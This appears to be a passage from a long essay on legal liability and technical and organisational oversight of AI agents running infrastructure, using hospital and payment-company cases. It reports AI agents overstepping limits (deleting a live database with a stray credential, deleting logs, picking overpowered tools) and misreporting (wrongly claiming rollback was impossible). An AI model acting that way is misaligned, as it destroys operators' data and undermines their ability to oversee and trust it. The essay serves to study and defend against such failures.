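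The first condition concerns the infrastructure. DATUREX's *Recital 55*, another reprint, shows that critical digital infrastructure means the kinds listed in point 8 of the annex to the EU's directive on critical entities. That list includes cloud providers, data centres and Domain Name System services, but not hospitals, which appear under another heading. The cloud provider would meet this condition if it used the agent to run its own service. The hospital may not meet it, because it is only a customer managing its own data.

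The second condition, that the agent be a safety component, is harder to meet. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission accepts that a system can qualify if its purpose is to prevent risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An agent that tidies up databases does not have that purpose. The patient's lawyer could argue that it qualifies because of the danger its failure would cause, since deleting hospital records did endanger a patient.

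The Commission's examples make that argument look weak. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not systems that handle trouble tickets, predict network load or optimise a network. In an electricity grid example, a faulty forecast could destabilise the supply, yet the forecasting system is not high-risk because its link to the harm is not direct enough. The hospital's records were at least one step further from the injury, since a doctor had to prescribe the drug. The guidelines are still a draft, and a court could read the Act differently, but on the present reading the Act's oversight duties do not cover most of the agents that run information infrastructure.

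The high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

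High-risk systems already in service by the December 2027 deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for years. The Act has no provision on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change of design, an important omission for agents whose vendors replace the model every few months.

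The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which now excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. And it weakened Article 4, one of the few duties that already applies to every company using AI at work. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they have to take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) concludes that the postponement mainly bought time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but those who think it demands too little agree on this point.

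### The security laws that apply to the hospital now

The hospital already has duties under laws that hardly mention AI. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to both the hospital and the cloud provider because it covers large and medium-sized organisations in sectors including healthcare and digital infrastructure. The directive defines an incident by its effect on data and services, so a deletion by the hospital's own agent counts as an incident, just as an attack would.

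Article 21 requires measures such as access control, backups, recovery plans and security in dealings with suppliers. Under Article 20, the management body must approve and oversee those measures and take training, and its members can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules. After a significant incident, Article 23 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later.

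The hospital's directors therefore cannot answer a regulator by blaming the engineer. They would have to show that they had approved sensible rules on what an agent may do with an employee's permissions. If the board never discussed the subject, that is evidence against them. However, NIS2 is a directive, so the exact duties and penalties depend on national law, and many countries missed the 17 October 2024 deadline for passing the necessary legislation. NIS2 also has no specific rules on who should watch an agent or how closely.

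If the victim had been the payment company from earlier examples, DORA would have applied instead. This regulation on digital resilience has covered banks, payment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Article 5 gives the management body ultimate responsibility for managing the company's technology risk, and Article 28 keeps a financial company fully responsible for its compliance when it buys services from others. DORA also gives European supervisors direct powers over technology suppliers they have designated as critical to finance, but no equivalent covers a hospital's agent vendor.

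The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the most useful of these laws to the patient. It treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, requires the hospital to be able to restore access to data promptly, and gives people a right to compensation under Article 82. In a 2023 judgment about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove that its security was appropriate. The patient would still have to prove that an infringement caused her injury, and the hospital's working backup would help its defence.

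### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The patient might prefer to sue the company that made the agent. Until now, she could have relied only on a product liability law from 1985, and lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, says that software is a product, including AI and software that customers use over the internet, and that its developer counts as the manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to pass their own versions of it.

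The patient has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor was careless. An agent is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and Article 7 requires courts to consider any ability to keep learning after its sale. Under Article 8, she could also claim against the model developer if the model was a defective component. If more than one company is liable, Article 12 makes their liability joint and several, and under Article 13 the vendor's liability to her does not shrink because the doctor or the cloud provider also contributed to the damage.

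The directive also partly solves the problem of proof. If she presents a plausible claim, Article 9 lets the court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refuses, its product is presumed defective under Article 10. The court can also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that her claim is likely to be right. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

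Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the hospital itself gets nothing. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not property or data used for professional purposes, and not purely financial loss. A neighbouring clinic that cancelled two days of appointments because it could not reach the hospital's records would have no claim under the directive. An agent that reached the market before the cut-off stays under the old law, though a substantial later modification can in effect make it a new product.

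The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue users of AI who were at fault. Medsker and Virmani point out that it has been withdrawn. A claim that the hospital was negligent therefore depends on the ordinary law of the hospital's country.

### What each party owes in the hospital case

The table puts these rules together, on the assumption that the agent is not high-risk and reached the market after 9 December 2026.

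| Party | What it could have changed | What it owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Whether to run the agent with full permissions | Reasonable care at work and an honest account of what happened | The hospital |
| Hospital | The engineer's role, the approval gate, the backups | Security measures and incident reports under NIS2, protection of records under the GDPR, competent treatment | Regulators and patients |
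| Cloud provider | Whether a deletion takes effect at once | Its own NIS2 duties, secure handling of data under the GDPR, whatever its contract promises | Regulators and the hospital |
| Agent vendor | Default permissions, warnings, built-in limits | A product without defects, plus its contract terms | Injured people and the hospital |
| Model developer | How cautiously the model acts | Documentation of the model's abilities and limits, and possibly liability for a defective component | The vendor, the EU's AI Office and injured people |

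Article 53 of the AI Act requires the model developer to document its model. This duty has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 and does not depend on the high-risk rules. If the agent were high-risk, Article 25 would also require the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs.

Every row has at least one duty in it, so someone answers for the harm in this case. The weak point is how contracts divide the losses between the companies. Suppose the deletion costs the hospital €4 million, and the vendor's contract limits its liability to one year's fees of €120,000. The hospital could recover at most 3% of its loss from the vendor, even if the agent was plainly at fault.

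Such a limit also affects how safe the agent is. If the chance of such a deletion is 1% a year, the expected loss is €40,000 a year, of which the vendor bears at most €1,200. A safeguard that cost €10,000 a year and prevented most deletions would save the hospital and the vendor money overall, but the vendor has almost no reason to build it unless the hospital asks and pays. A large bank might negotiate a higher limit, but most hospitals probably can't, especially if every vendor offers similar terms.

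An article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some companies preparing for Article 26 make the related mistake of assuming that oversight is the vendor's job. The article predates the postponement, but the mistake does not depend on the date. In the hospital, it would produce the active responsibility gap described above.

### What binds companies in the United States

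The United States has no general federal law on the oversight of AI agents, so an American version of the case would depend on older rules. The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health records, requires hospitals to control access, log activity in their systems and keep restorable backups of records. It also applies directly to cloud providers that store such records. Federal regulators can fine either the hospital or the provider, but patients cannot sue under HIPAA.

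The patient would sue under state law instead, most simply for negligence. It is uncertain whether she could treat the agent as a defective product, because American courts have not agreed on when software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim over a chatbot app to proceed, but that was an early ruling in one case. The hospital's claim would be harder to win than the patient's, because most states restrict claims for purely financial loss between companies that could have protected themselves by contract.

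California's AB 316, a 2025 law in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or share the fault with others. The law therefore closes the simplest form of the responsibility gap but does not address the problem of many hands.

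The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, advises organisations to define and document who oversees an AI system. Following it is voluntary, although a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

Bills in Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. One, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the hospital case, this would shift pressure to the model developer, the party that the present rules reach least. The patient is clearly a third party. The hospital chose to use the agent, so its position would depend on the final wording, as would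 that of an agent vendor that had altered the model's instructions. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance written specifically for AI agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before using it, make named people accountable, add technical controls, and tell users what they are responsible for. These recommendations apply whether or not the agent is a safety component.

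The framework's advice fits the hospital case closely. It recommends that an organisation require human approval at points where an agent could do something serious or irreversible, such as permanently deleting data. The organisation should also divide responsibilities among its managers, developers, security staff and users, and settle them by contract with outside suppliers. The framework also recognises automation bias and recommends checking over time whether human oversight still works.

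A hospital that followed Singapore's framework would probably not have lost its records. But the framework carries no penalties of its own, so a hospital in a hurry could ignore it until something went wrong. The EU's oversight duties are binding but probably do not cover this agent. The most useful rule for infrastructure would combine the scope of Singapore's framework with the binding force of EU law. For instance, NIS2 regulators could ask how an organisation limits and supervises agents that can make irreversible changes. Article 21 of NIS2 seems broad enough to allow this without a new law.

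### Which gaps are real

The moral gap, where nobody deserves blame for a harm, matters least in practice. In most realistic cases, somebody gave an agent too much authority or failed to check its work, and that person or organisation deserves some of the blame. If everyone was careful, there may be nobody to blame, but an injured patient, for example, can still receive compensation, and the hospital still has to explain the harm to a regulator.

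One problem is proving what happened. Better records would help, as would courts willing to use the new presumptions. The other is the gap between the hospital and its suppliers, which comes from their contracts and bargaining power. Neither problem removes responsibility, but both can leave the cost with a party that had little control over the agent.

The law does seem to have two gaps. First, people and firms that depend on infrastructure but have no contract with its operator often cannot claim for purely financial loss, in Europe or America. This gap predates AI and applies equally to an outage caused by a technician. It is large because one failure can cause small losses to millions of people. Second, no binding EU rule clearly requires effective human oversight of an ordinary operations agent, now or after December 2027.

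The fifth premise is therefore too strong. Someone usually answers for the harm, and in regulated sectors this includes the directors. But a weaker version still holds, because pressure falls mainly on the organisation that uses the agent and on its engineers, while those who could make every copy of the agent safer face much less of it.

Extending Article 26 to every operations agent would not by itself produce effective oversight. The competence, training, authority and support it requires correspond quite well to the knowledge and power an overseer needs. But even if the hospital named the engineer as overseer, paid for a course and granted the right to stop the agent, the agent could still finish a deletion before the engineer noticed, as happened at PocketOS. Article 26 also does not limit how many agents one person may oversee, and Article 14's main remedy for overreliance on the machine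 is for people to stay aware of the risk.

Regulators would also struggle to tell good oversight from bad. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which are expensive and must be repeated in each setting. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, distinguishes a record that oversight occurred from evidence of what the reviewer saw and could have done at the time. Few hospitals could produce that evidence, though most could produce the record on request.

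A duty to assign an overseer is still worth having. If the law requires a competent person with enough support, a hospital that gave one engineer 400 requests a day has broken it. This gives the engineer a defence against being blamed for harm they had little power to prevent, and gives managers a reason to support overseers better.

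## Technical means of keeping control

The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds, before an overseer could have intervened. Technical controls can reduce the harm from such mistakes by restricting what an agent can do, making it wait, or keeping a way to undo its work. Each control misses some errors, so a company needs several that fail for different reasons.

Consider how they would apply to one routine database change. The payment company from earlier examples texts its customers a code to confirm large payments. Its database holds 40 million phone numbers without country codes, and the company asks an agent to convert them to the international format. The agent plans four steps:

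1. Add an empty column to the customer table.
2. Convert each number and write the result in the new column.
3. Switch the payment service from the old column to the new one.
4. Delete the old column.

The plan contains two mistakes. The agent takes each country code from the customer's billing address, which gives the wrong code for the 0.5% of customers whose phone is from another country. It has also overlooked a month-end fraud report that still reads the old column.

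Cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve a goal, so a company has to enforce its limits outside the model, for example in the database's access rules. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly would keep agents away from its customers' phone numbers and from much of the work for which AWS and Microsoft sell agents.

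### A separate identity and minimal permissions

An agent that uses an engineer's account can do anything the engineer can. According to Amazon, this is how Kiro got the access it needed to delete a live environment. The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and, under the principle of least privilege, only the access its task requires.

*Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that issues a digital certificate to each agent when it starts, so services can identify which agent is making a request. Each agent can reach only the services the company has explicitly allowed. The platform keeps credentials out of the text the model reads, so a malicious instruction hidden in a log file cannot make the model reveal them.

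Access to a permitted service can still be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to the tools an agent can see, the steps at which it may use them, the objects it may change, the data it gets back and the authority it can pass to other agents. The payment company could let its agent write only to the new phone column and show it masked numbers instead of full ones. The agent would have permission to delete the old column only during the fourth step. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls this just-in-time provisioning, in which an agent receives a credential only for the action it is about to perform.

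Companies rarely give people such narrow access, because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is possible for agents, since their tasks arrive as text and software can work out from that text which permissions are needed. It adds that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. But an agent can find other credentials, as the one at PocketOS did in an unrelated file. Companies therefore also have to keep stray credentials out of an agent's reach and, as the agencies advise, stop agents from changing their own permissions.

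Agents are unlikely to restrain themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The methods for restraining them are also immature. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), current agent software offers only limited management of permissions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is still a draft concept paper.

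Permissions can also be too narrow. An agent that lacks one permission it needs during an outage cannot finish its repair, and an engineer under pressure may respond by granting it full access.

In the phone number change, permissions protect the company's other data but prevent neither mistake. The agent needs permission to fill the new column and delete the old one, so it can do both wrongly without exceeding its authority.

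### Approval gates graded by reversibility

A gate is most useful before an action that the company cannot undo. The four steps differ a good deal in this respect:

| Step | How the company could undo it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Add the new column | Delete it while it is empty | Nobody |
| Convert the numbers | Clear the new column | Nobody, but a program checks the result |
| Switch the service | Switch back, although some codes have already gone to the wrong phones | An engineer |
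| Delete the old column | Restore it from a backup, which lacks recent changes | An engineer who knows which programs use the table |

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, similarly recommend that people review only some AI-written medication instructions. Their design sends a text to a human reviewer if it fails an automatic check, contains a safety-critical passage or is highly uncertain. They have not yet tested the design with reviewers.

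A simple calculation can help a company decide where to put its gates. Suppose a change has a probability p of being wrong, a reviewer has a probability c of catching the error, and an uncaught error costs L. Without a gate, the expected loss is pL. With a gate it falls to p(1 − c)L, but the company has to pay for the review. The company should therefore ask a human when

$$p \times c \times L > r$$

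where r is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Suppose that for the deletion of the old column, p is 0.1%, c is 0.6 and L is $2 million. The gate is then worth 0.001 × 0.6 × $2,000,000 = $1,200. Suppose also that a change to an alarm threshold has a 1% chance of being wrong but would cost only $200 if it were. With the same reviewer, that gate is worth $1.20. If a 15-minute review costs $30, the company should ask a person about the deletion and let the threshold change through, even though the threshold change is ten times as likely to be wrong. These estimates do not have to be precise, since the gate on the deletion would still cover its cost if the company had overestimated p by a factor of 40.

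The calculation treats c as fixed, but every extra gate uses some of the reviewer's attention. Jerry and colleagues cite research showing that people intervene less well under a high workload, and the testers in Anthropic's study blocked fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. Suppose an engineer reviews five changes like the deletion each day, with c at 0.6. Those gates save an expected $6,000 a day. The company then adds gates for 95 changes like the alarm threshold, and c falls to 0.2 for all 100 changes. The original five gates now save $2,000 a day, and the 95 new ones save $38 in total. The expected saving has fallen by almost $4,000 a day, before counting the engineer's time.

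Those values of c are invented, but a much smaller drop would still make the extra gates harmful. If one more $1.20 gate lowered c at the five important gates by only 0.001, it would cost the company $10 a day.

The cost of delay matters most during an outage. If each minute of downtime costs $1,000, waiting 15 minutes for an approval costs $15,000, so a gate worth $1,200 costs more than it saves. Agents should still need approval to delete things in an emergency. The company can restrict emergency repairs to actions it can undo, which keeps L small, and leave deletions until the service is running again.

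Gates also fail when an agent can avoid them. If an agent rates the risk of its own actions, it may mistakenly rate a dangerous one as safe, so a fixed list should specify which operations need approval. The list also has to cover the combined size of changes, because an agent could otherwise make 10,000 small changes without approval that would have needed it as a single change.

### Dry runs and gradual release

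A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. For the phone numbers, the company could run the conversion on a recent copy of the database. The engineer would see how many rows it changes, how long it takes and what some of the converted numbers look like. Dry runs are useful for revealing commands that fail or affect too much. One might have exposed the mistake at PocketOS, where the agent wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging copy.

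This dry run would probably reveal neither mistake. The wrong numbers have a valid format, the copy does not text any customers, and the fraud report is not running. A preview can also be out of date by the time the agent acts, like the outdated check that the slow program relied on in the AWS outage.

At the third step, the company could release the change gradually by using the new numbers for 1% of its customers and watching how many confirm their payments. About 2,000 of these 400,000 people have the wrong country code. Switching all customers at once would affect 200,000 people with wrong codes.

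The company also has to wait for enough payments to notice the problem. Suppose 2% of confirmations normally fail, and the wrong country codes raise this to 2.5%. Among 1,000 payments, the company would expect 25 failures instead of 20, which could easily be chance. Among 10,000 payments it would expect 250 instead of 200, a difference of about 3.5 standard deviations.

A patient company would therefore catch the wrong country codes. It would catch the broken fraud report only if the trial included the end of a month and the report had already lost its data. Deleting a column is hard to do gradually because the column disappears for every customer at once.

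### Automatic checks and rollback

An automatic check compares the result of a change with conditions the company set beforehand, and it can trigger a rollback if the result does not meet them. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system's success message does not show that the service has recovered. At the third step, a useful check would count confirmed payments. If too many payments failed, the payment service would return to the old column.

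That works well only if the company has kept both columns up to date. Otherwise, customers who changed their number after the switch would get their old number back. Rollback also cannot recall codes that have already gone to strangers' phones. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small real case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

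A company can make many deletions reversible by postponing them. At the fourth step, the agent could rename the old column instead of deleting it. When the fraud report failed at the end of the month, an engineer would change the name back without losing any data. The company could delete the column after 60 days without trouble. Railway's 48-hour delay uses the same idea but would be too short for a monthly report.

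### Undo and retry in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, made rollback part of an agent's search for a repair. STRATUS gives each state of a system a severity score:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 N$$

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and N the number of unhealthy machines. The weights reflect how much each matters. A repair then proceeds as follows:

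1. The repair agent records the current state of the system.
2. It carries out up to 20 commands, during which no other agent may change anything.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes.
4. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last, and the repair agent can try something else.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while the service is down and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises the severity to 30, and undoing it brings the severity back to 15. The guarantee that repairs will not make things worse therefore covers only the states before and after a repair, and users still experience the severity of 30 until the upgrade is undone.

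To keep every action reversible, STRATUS rejects destructive commands or replaces them, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. It also uses dry runs where it can.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with six for the next best agent. It solved nine of 18 in another benchmark, ITBench, where the comparison agent succeeded 9.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the method and repeated the AIOpsLab test:

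| Version | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs damage the system further and make it harder to fix.

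Thirteen problems are too few for an exact estimate, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may find the right repair sooner and gain less from retrying. The ITBench result is weaker than it looks, because in eight problems STRATUS relied on restarting a component to remove the planted fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting that survives a restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

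A live company would also struggle to stop other people from making changes during a repair. If an engineer changes a setting while the agent is working, restoring the earlier state could erase the engineer's change. The severity score would miss both mistakes in the phone number change, because a text to the wrong phone raises no alert unless someone has set one up, and a broken monthly report does not make a machine unhealthy.

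### Logs the agent cannot alter

Operators need a record of an agent's actions that does not depend on the agent's own account, which may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. The agent must also be unable to alter or delete the record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imaginary agent that installs updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs.

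The database itself, or a program between it and the agent, should therefore write the log. To make tampering visible, that program can attach a hash to each entry. A hash is a short code computed from some data, which in practice changes whenever the data changes. Here the program computes it from the new entry and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

Altering an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. An auditor who has kept the latest hash somewhere else can recalculate the chain and see that it no longer matches. This reveals tampering but does not recover the original entry, so the company also needs a second copy of the log.

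A useful log entry records the agent, the model version, the command, its result, who approved the command and what that person saw. If a fraud report fails because an agent renamed a column, an engineer can search the log for that column and find out within minutes which agent renamed it and why the reviewer thought the change was safe.

Logs prevent nothing by themselves, and they help only if someone has a reason to read them. Anthropic's logs contained the false police tip for ten weeks before anyone noticed. The agencies point out that agents' logs are often large and repetitive, and that an agent's tools may act outside the area a company monitors. Nispel adds in *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that almost nothing about why an agent acted can be learned from a record of what it did. Nispel works for a network equipment vendor, but the point is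 consistent with the difficulty of explaining the PocketOS deletion.

### A stop function and a manual route

A stop function has to work when the agent is malfunctioning. It should therefore cancel the agent's credentials and block any further commands, rather than rely on the agent to respond to a stop message.

A stop function is useful against errors that take time. If the agent converts 20,000 phone numbers a second, all 40 million take about 33 minutes. An engineer who notices the wrong country codes after five minutes and stops the job prevents 85% of the conversions. A stop function could not have saved the database at PocketOS, because that error happened too quickly for anyone to interrupt it.

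Stopping an agent can also leave some of its work running. The agent may have started a job that the database continues by itself, or passed work to another agent with its own credentials. Some services check a permission once and then keep accepting it, which the agencies warn against. Stopping halfway can also cause trouble if another program expects all the numbers in one format. The company can avoid this by converting the numbers in batches of 10,000 and having the database either complete or reverse each batch as a whole. It should also test the stop function on a running job, since a test on an idle agent would miss most of these problems.

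After the agent is stopped, somebody has to finish or reverse its work. A manual route lets operators do this without the agent, using their own accounts, a direct connection to the database and written instructions for returning to the old column. This route should share as little as possible with the agent. If the agent and the operators log in through the same identity system, one failure can shut out both, much as the FAA lost its backup communications because they ran on the main network.

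Emergency accounts are themselves a risk because they usually have very broad powers. The company should keep the credentials where no agent can find them and raise an alarm whenever someone uses an emergency account. Even with these precautions, the accounts are of little use unless operators have practised using them.

### AI reviewers of AI changes

The agencies recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against company policy before the first agent carries them out. For actions with moderate stakes, they recommend approval by several agents. High-stakes actions should also need a person's approval.

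AI reviewers do not get tired, and they are cheap enough to check every change. Suppose an AI review costs five cents and catches 80% of errors. Reviewing a change to the alarm threshold is then worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $200 = $1.60, or 32 times what the review costs. A human review of the same change would have a net loss of almost $29.

The value of adding a second AI reviewer depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 2% of changes are wrong and each reviewer catches 80% of those. The share of all changes that are wrong and get past both reviewers is

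$$0.02 \times 0.2 \times q$$

where q is the chance that the second reviewer misses an error that the first has missed. If their misses are independent, q is 0.2 and 0.08% get through, or eight in every 10,000 changes. If they miss the same errors, q is 1 and 0.4% get through, or 40 in 10,000, which is no better than one reviewer alone. A value halfway between, 0.6, would let through 24.

Two copies of one model with the same information are likely to make many of the same errors. Zhao and colleagues list this among the risks of agentic operations, where agents can agree because they share a false assumption. They conclude that voting reduces such shared errors but does not remove them in mABC, a system in which several agents vote on the cause of a fault.

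Using a reviewer model from another developer may help, but giving the reviewer different evidence can matter more. Suppose the agent and its reviewer both search the company's main code collection for programs that use the old phone column. Both miss the fraud report because another team keeps the report's code elsewhere. A better model would miss it too if it searched only there. An ordinary program that listed every query to the column in the past 35 days would find the report. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend fixed validation programs and a reviewer assigned to look for contrary evidence.

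A company can estimate q by planting errors in test changes. If it plants 500 and the first reviewer misses 100, the share of those 100 that the second also misses is an estimate of q. The company would have to repeat the test when either model changes.

False alarms reduce the amount of work that AI review saves. If 9,800 of 10,000 changes are good, a reviewer that wrongly refuses 5% of those sends back 490 good changes along with the 160 bad ones it catches. If engineers have to settle all 650 refusals, they could have more than they can review properly.

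AI review also lowers the value of a human gate, but not necessarily enough to justify removing it. If an AI reviewer catches 80% of wrong deletions, the chance that a deletion reaching the engineer is wrong falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%. With c still at 0.6, the human gate is worth $240, or eight times its cost. The gate would be worth less if the engineer tended to miss the same errors as the AI, or trusted a change more because the AI had approved it.

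### The four-plane architecture

Having found only two systems that could change anything, Zhao and colleagues propose an architecture for giving agents that power more safely. It has four parts, which they call planes:

| Plane | What it does | In the phone number change |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Collects records and attaches a source and time to each | Lists the programs that recently read the old column |
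| Cognitive | Compares explanations and plans the next step | Plans the conversion |
| Tool | Passes requests through a broker that enforces permissions and budgets | Lets the agent write only to the new column |
| Assurance | Checks conditions, approvals and results, and triggers rollbacks | Holds the deletion until an engineer approves it |

The agent can investigate freely within its read permissions, but every change must pass through the assurance plane. The result of the change returns to the agent as new evidence. The agent gets specific tools, such as one for renaming a column, instead of an unrestricted command line. Each tool has declared inputs and side effects, so the broker can check a request before carrying it out.

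Separating the planes makes it easier to find out why something went wrong. If the agent deletes a column that the fraud report needs, either the evidence plane had no record of the report or the assurance plane did not require anyone to check. The fix is better records in the first case and a stricter condition on deletions in the second.

The design protects nothing if the agent can bypass the broker, as it could with a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS. Zhao and colleagues derived the architecture from existing systems and did not test it as a whole, so it would rate E0 on their own evidence scale.

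### A gradual path to more authority

Zhao and colleagues also describe how a company could increase an agent's authority in stages:

1. The company links each service to its versions, owners and performance targets, and chooses a first action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically.
2. It replays past incidents and compares the agent with fixed rules, older diagnostic models and what its operators did at the time.
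3. In "shadow mode", the agent investigates live incidents but cannot change anything.
4. The agent carries out specific actions after an engineer approves them, with a preview and a rollback plan.
5. After repeated success in shadow mode and on small parts of the live system, the agent may carry out a narrow set of reversible actions alone.

Converting the phone numbers would be a poor first task because the company will do it only once. Restarting a failed copy of a service would be better, since it happens often and a program can check whether it worked. Narya, the only system with controlled evidence from production, followed a similar approach, with a small set of actions and nine experiments on live systems.

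The company should be ready to take authority away again. If the agent starts taking actions that its evidence does not support, or if the available measurements change, Zhao and colleagues would return it to shadow mode until it passes new tests. They expect agents to gain authority over many narrow sets of actions rather than general control of a system. That seems sensible, because an agent's success at restarting services is little evidence that it can safely delete data.

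Zhao and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often people override the agent. But neither a low number of overrides nor a record of approvals shows that reviewers are still paying attention.

The path could also be slow. Suppose a company returns its agent to shadow mode for six weeks of tests whenever its vendor releases a new model, and a new model arrives every four months. The agent would then spend about a third of its time unable to change anything.

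## Organisational means of keeping people able to take over

Whenever a company suspends an agent, whether for six weeks of tests or ten minutes of an outage, its operators have to do the agent's work. Keeping them able to do it mostly takes ordinary management decisions about who is in charge of the agent, who gets time to practise, and whom the company hires. These arrangements cost money every month but are visibly useful only occasionally, so they are easy to cut.

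### Owners, reviewers and practice

Each agent needs a named owner who knows what it may do and can suspend it without asking anyone. The owner should be a person rather than a team, because each member of a team can assume that another is watching. Agents also work at night, so the owner needs a deputy with the same power on every shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from approving an agent's output should oversee it. This would rule out, for example, a manager whose bonus depends on how many incidents the agent closes.

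Someone who knows the affected system should review each change, even if a more senior person is available. Under the sign-off rule that Amazon reportedly planned, a senior engineer could have approved a change to a service they had never worked on. For the phone number change, the best reviewer would have been whoever maintains the monthly fraud report, however junior. Reviewers also need time set aside for this work. If the company judges engineers by how many features they release, time spent on careful review counts against them, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest dropping such targets and rewarding good oversight.

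Practice is harder to arrange because agents handle most of the incidents that operators would otherwise practise on. Suppose the payment company has ten operators and 200 incidents a month, and agents handle 90% of them. The other 20 leave each operator with two a month. If the company reserves another 20 routine incidents for people, each operator gets four. If each reserved incident takes an hour, this adds 20 hours of work a month and some delay, which the company can limit by choosing incidents that customers barely notice. Operators can also practise during urgent incidents by writing down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment, and recommend it because people who see a machine's answer first tend to agree with it.

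Rotating people between supervision and manual work may also improve their supervision. In a 1996 experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. Participants missed most of the automation's failures at first, but those who then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes noticed significantly more once the automation resumed. Such a quick improvement probably came from renewed attention rather than recovered skill. Rotating people between systems also means that at least two people know each one.

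A recovery drill tests whether these arrangements have worked. The company could cancel its agents' credentials on a copy of the payment service, delete the copy's database, and time how long the operators take to restore it from a backup. It should not always choose its best operators for the drill, because they may be on holiday during a real failure. Running the live service without agents for one day a month can reveal problems that a copy would miss, such as an emergency password that no longer works. It is also riskier, so the company should begin with services whose failure would matter least.

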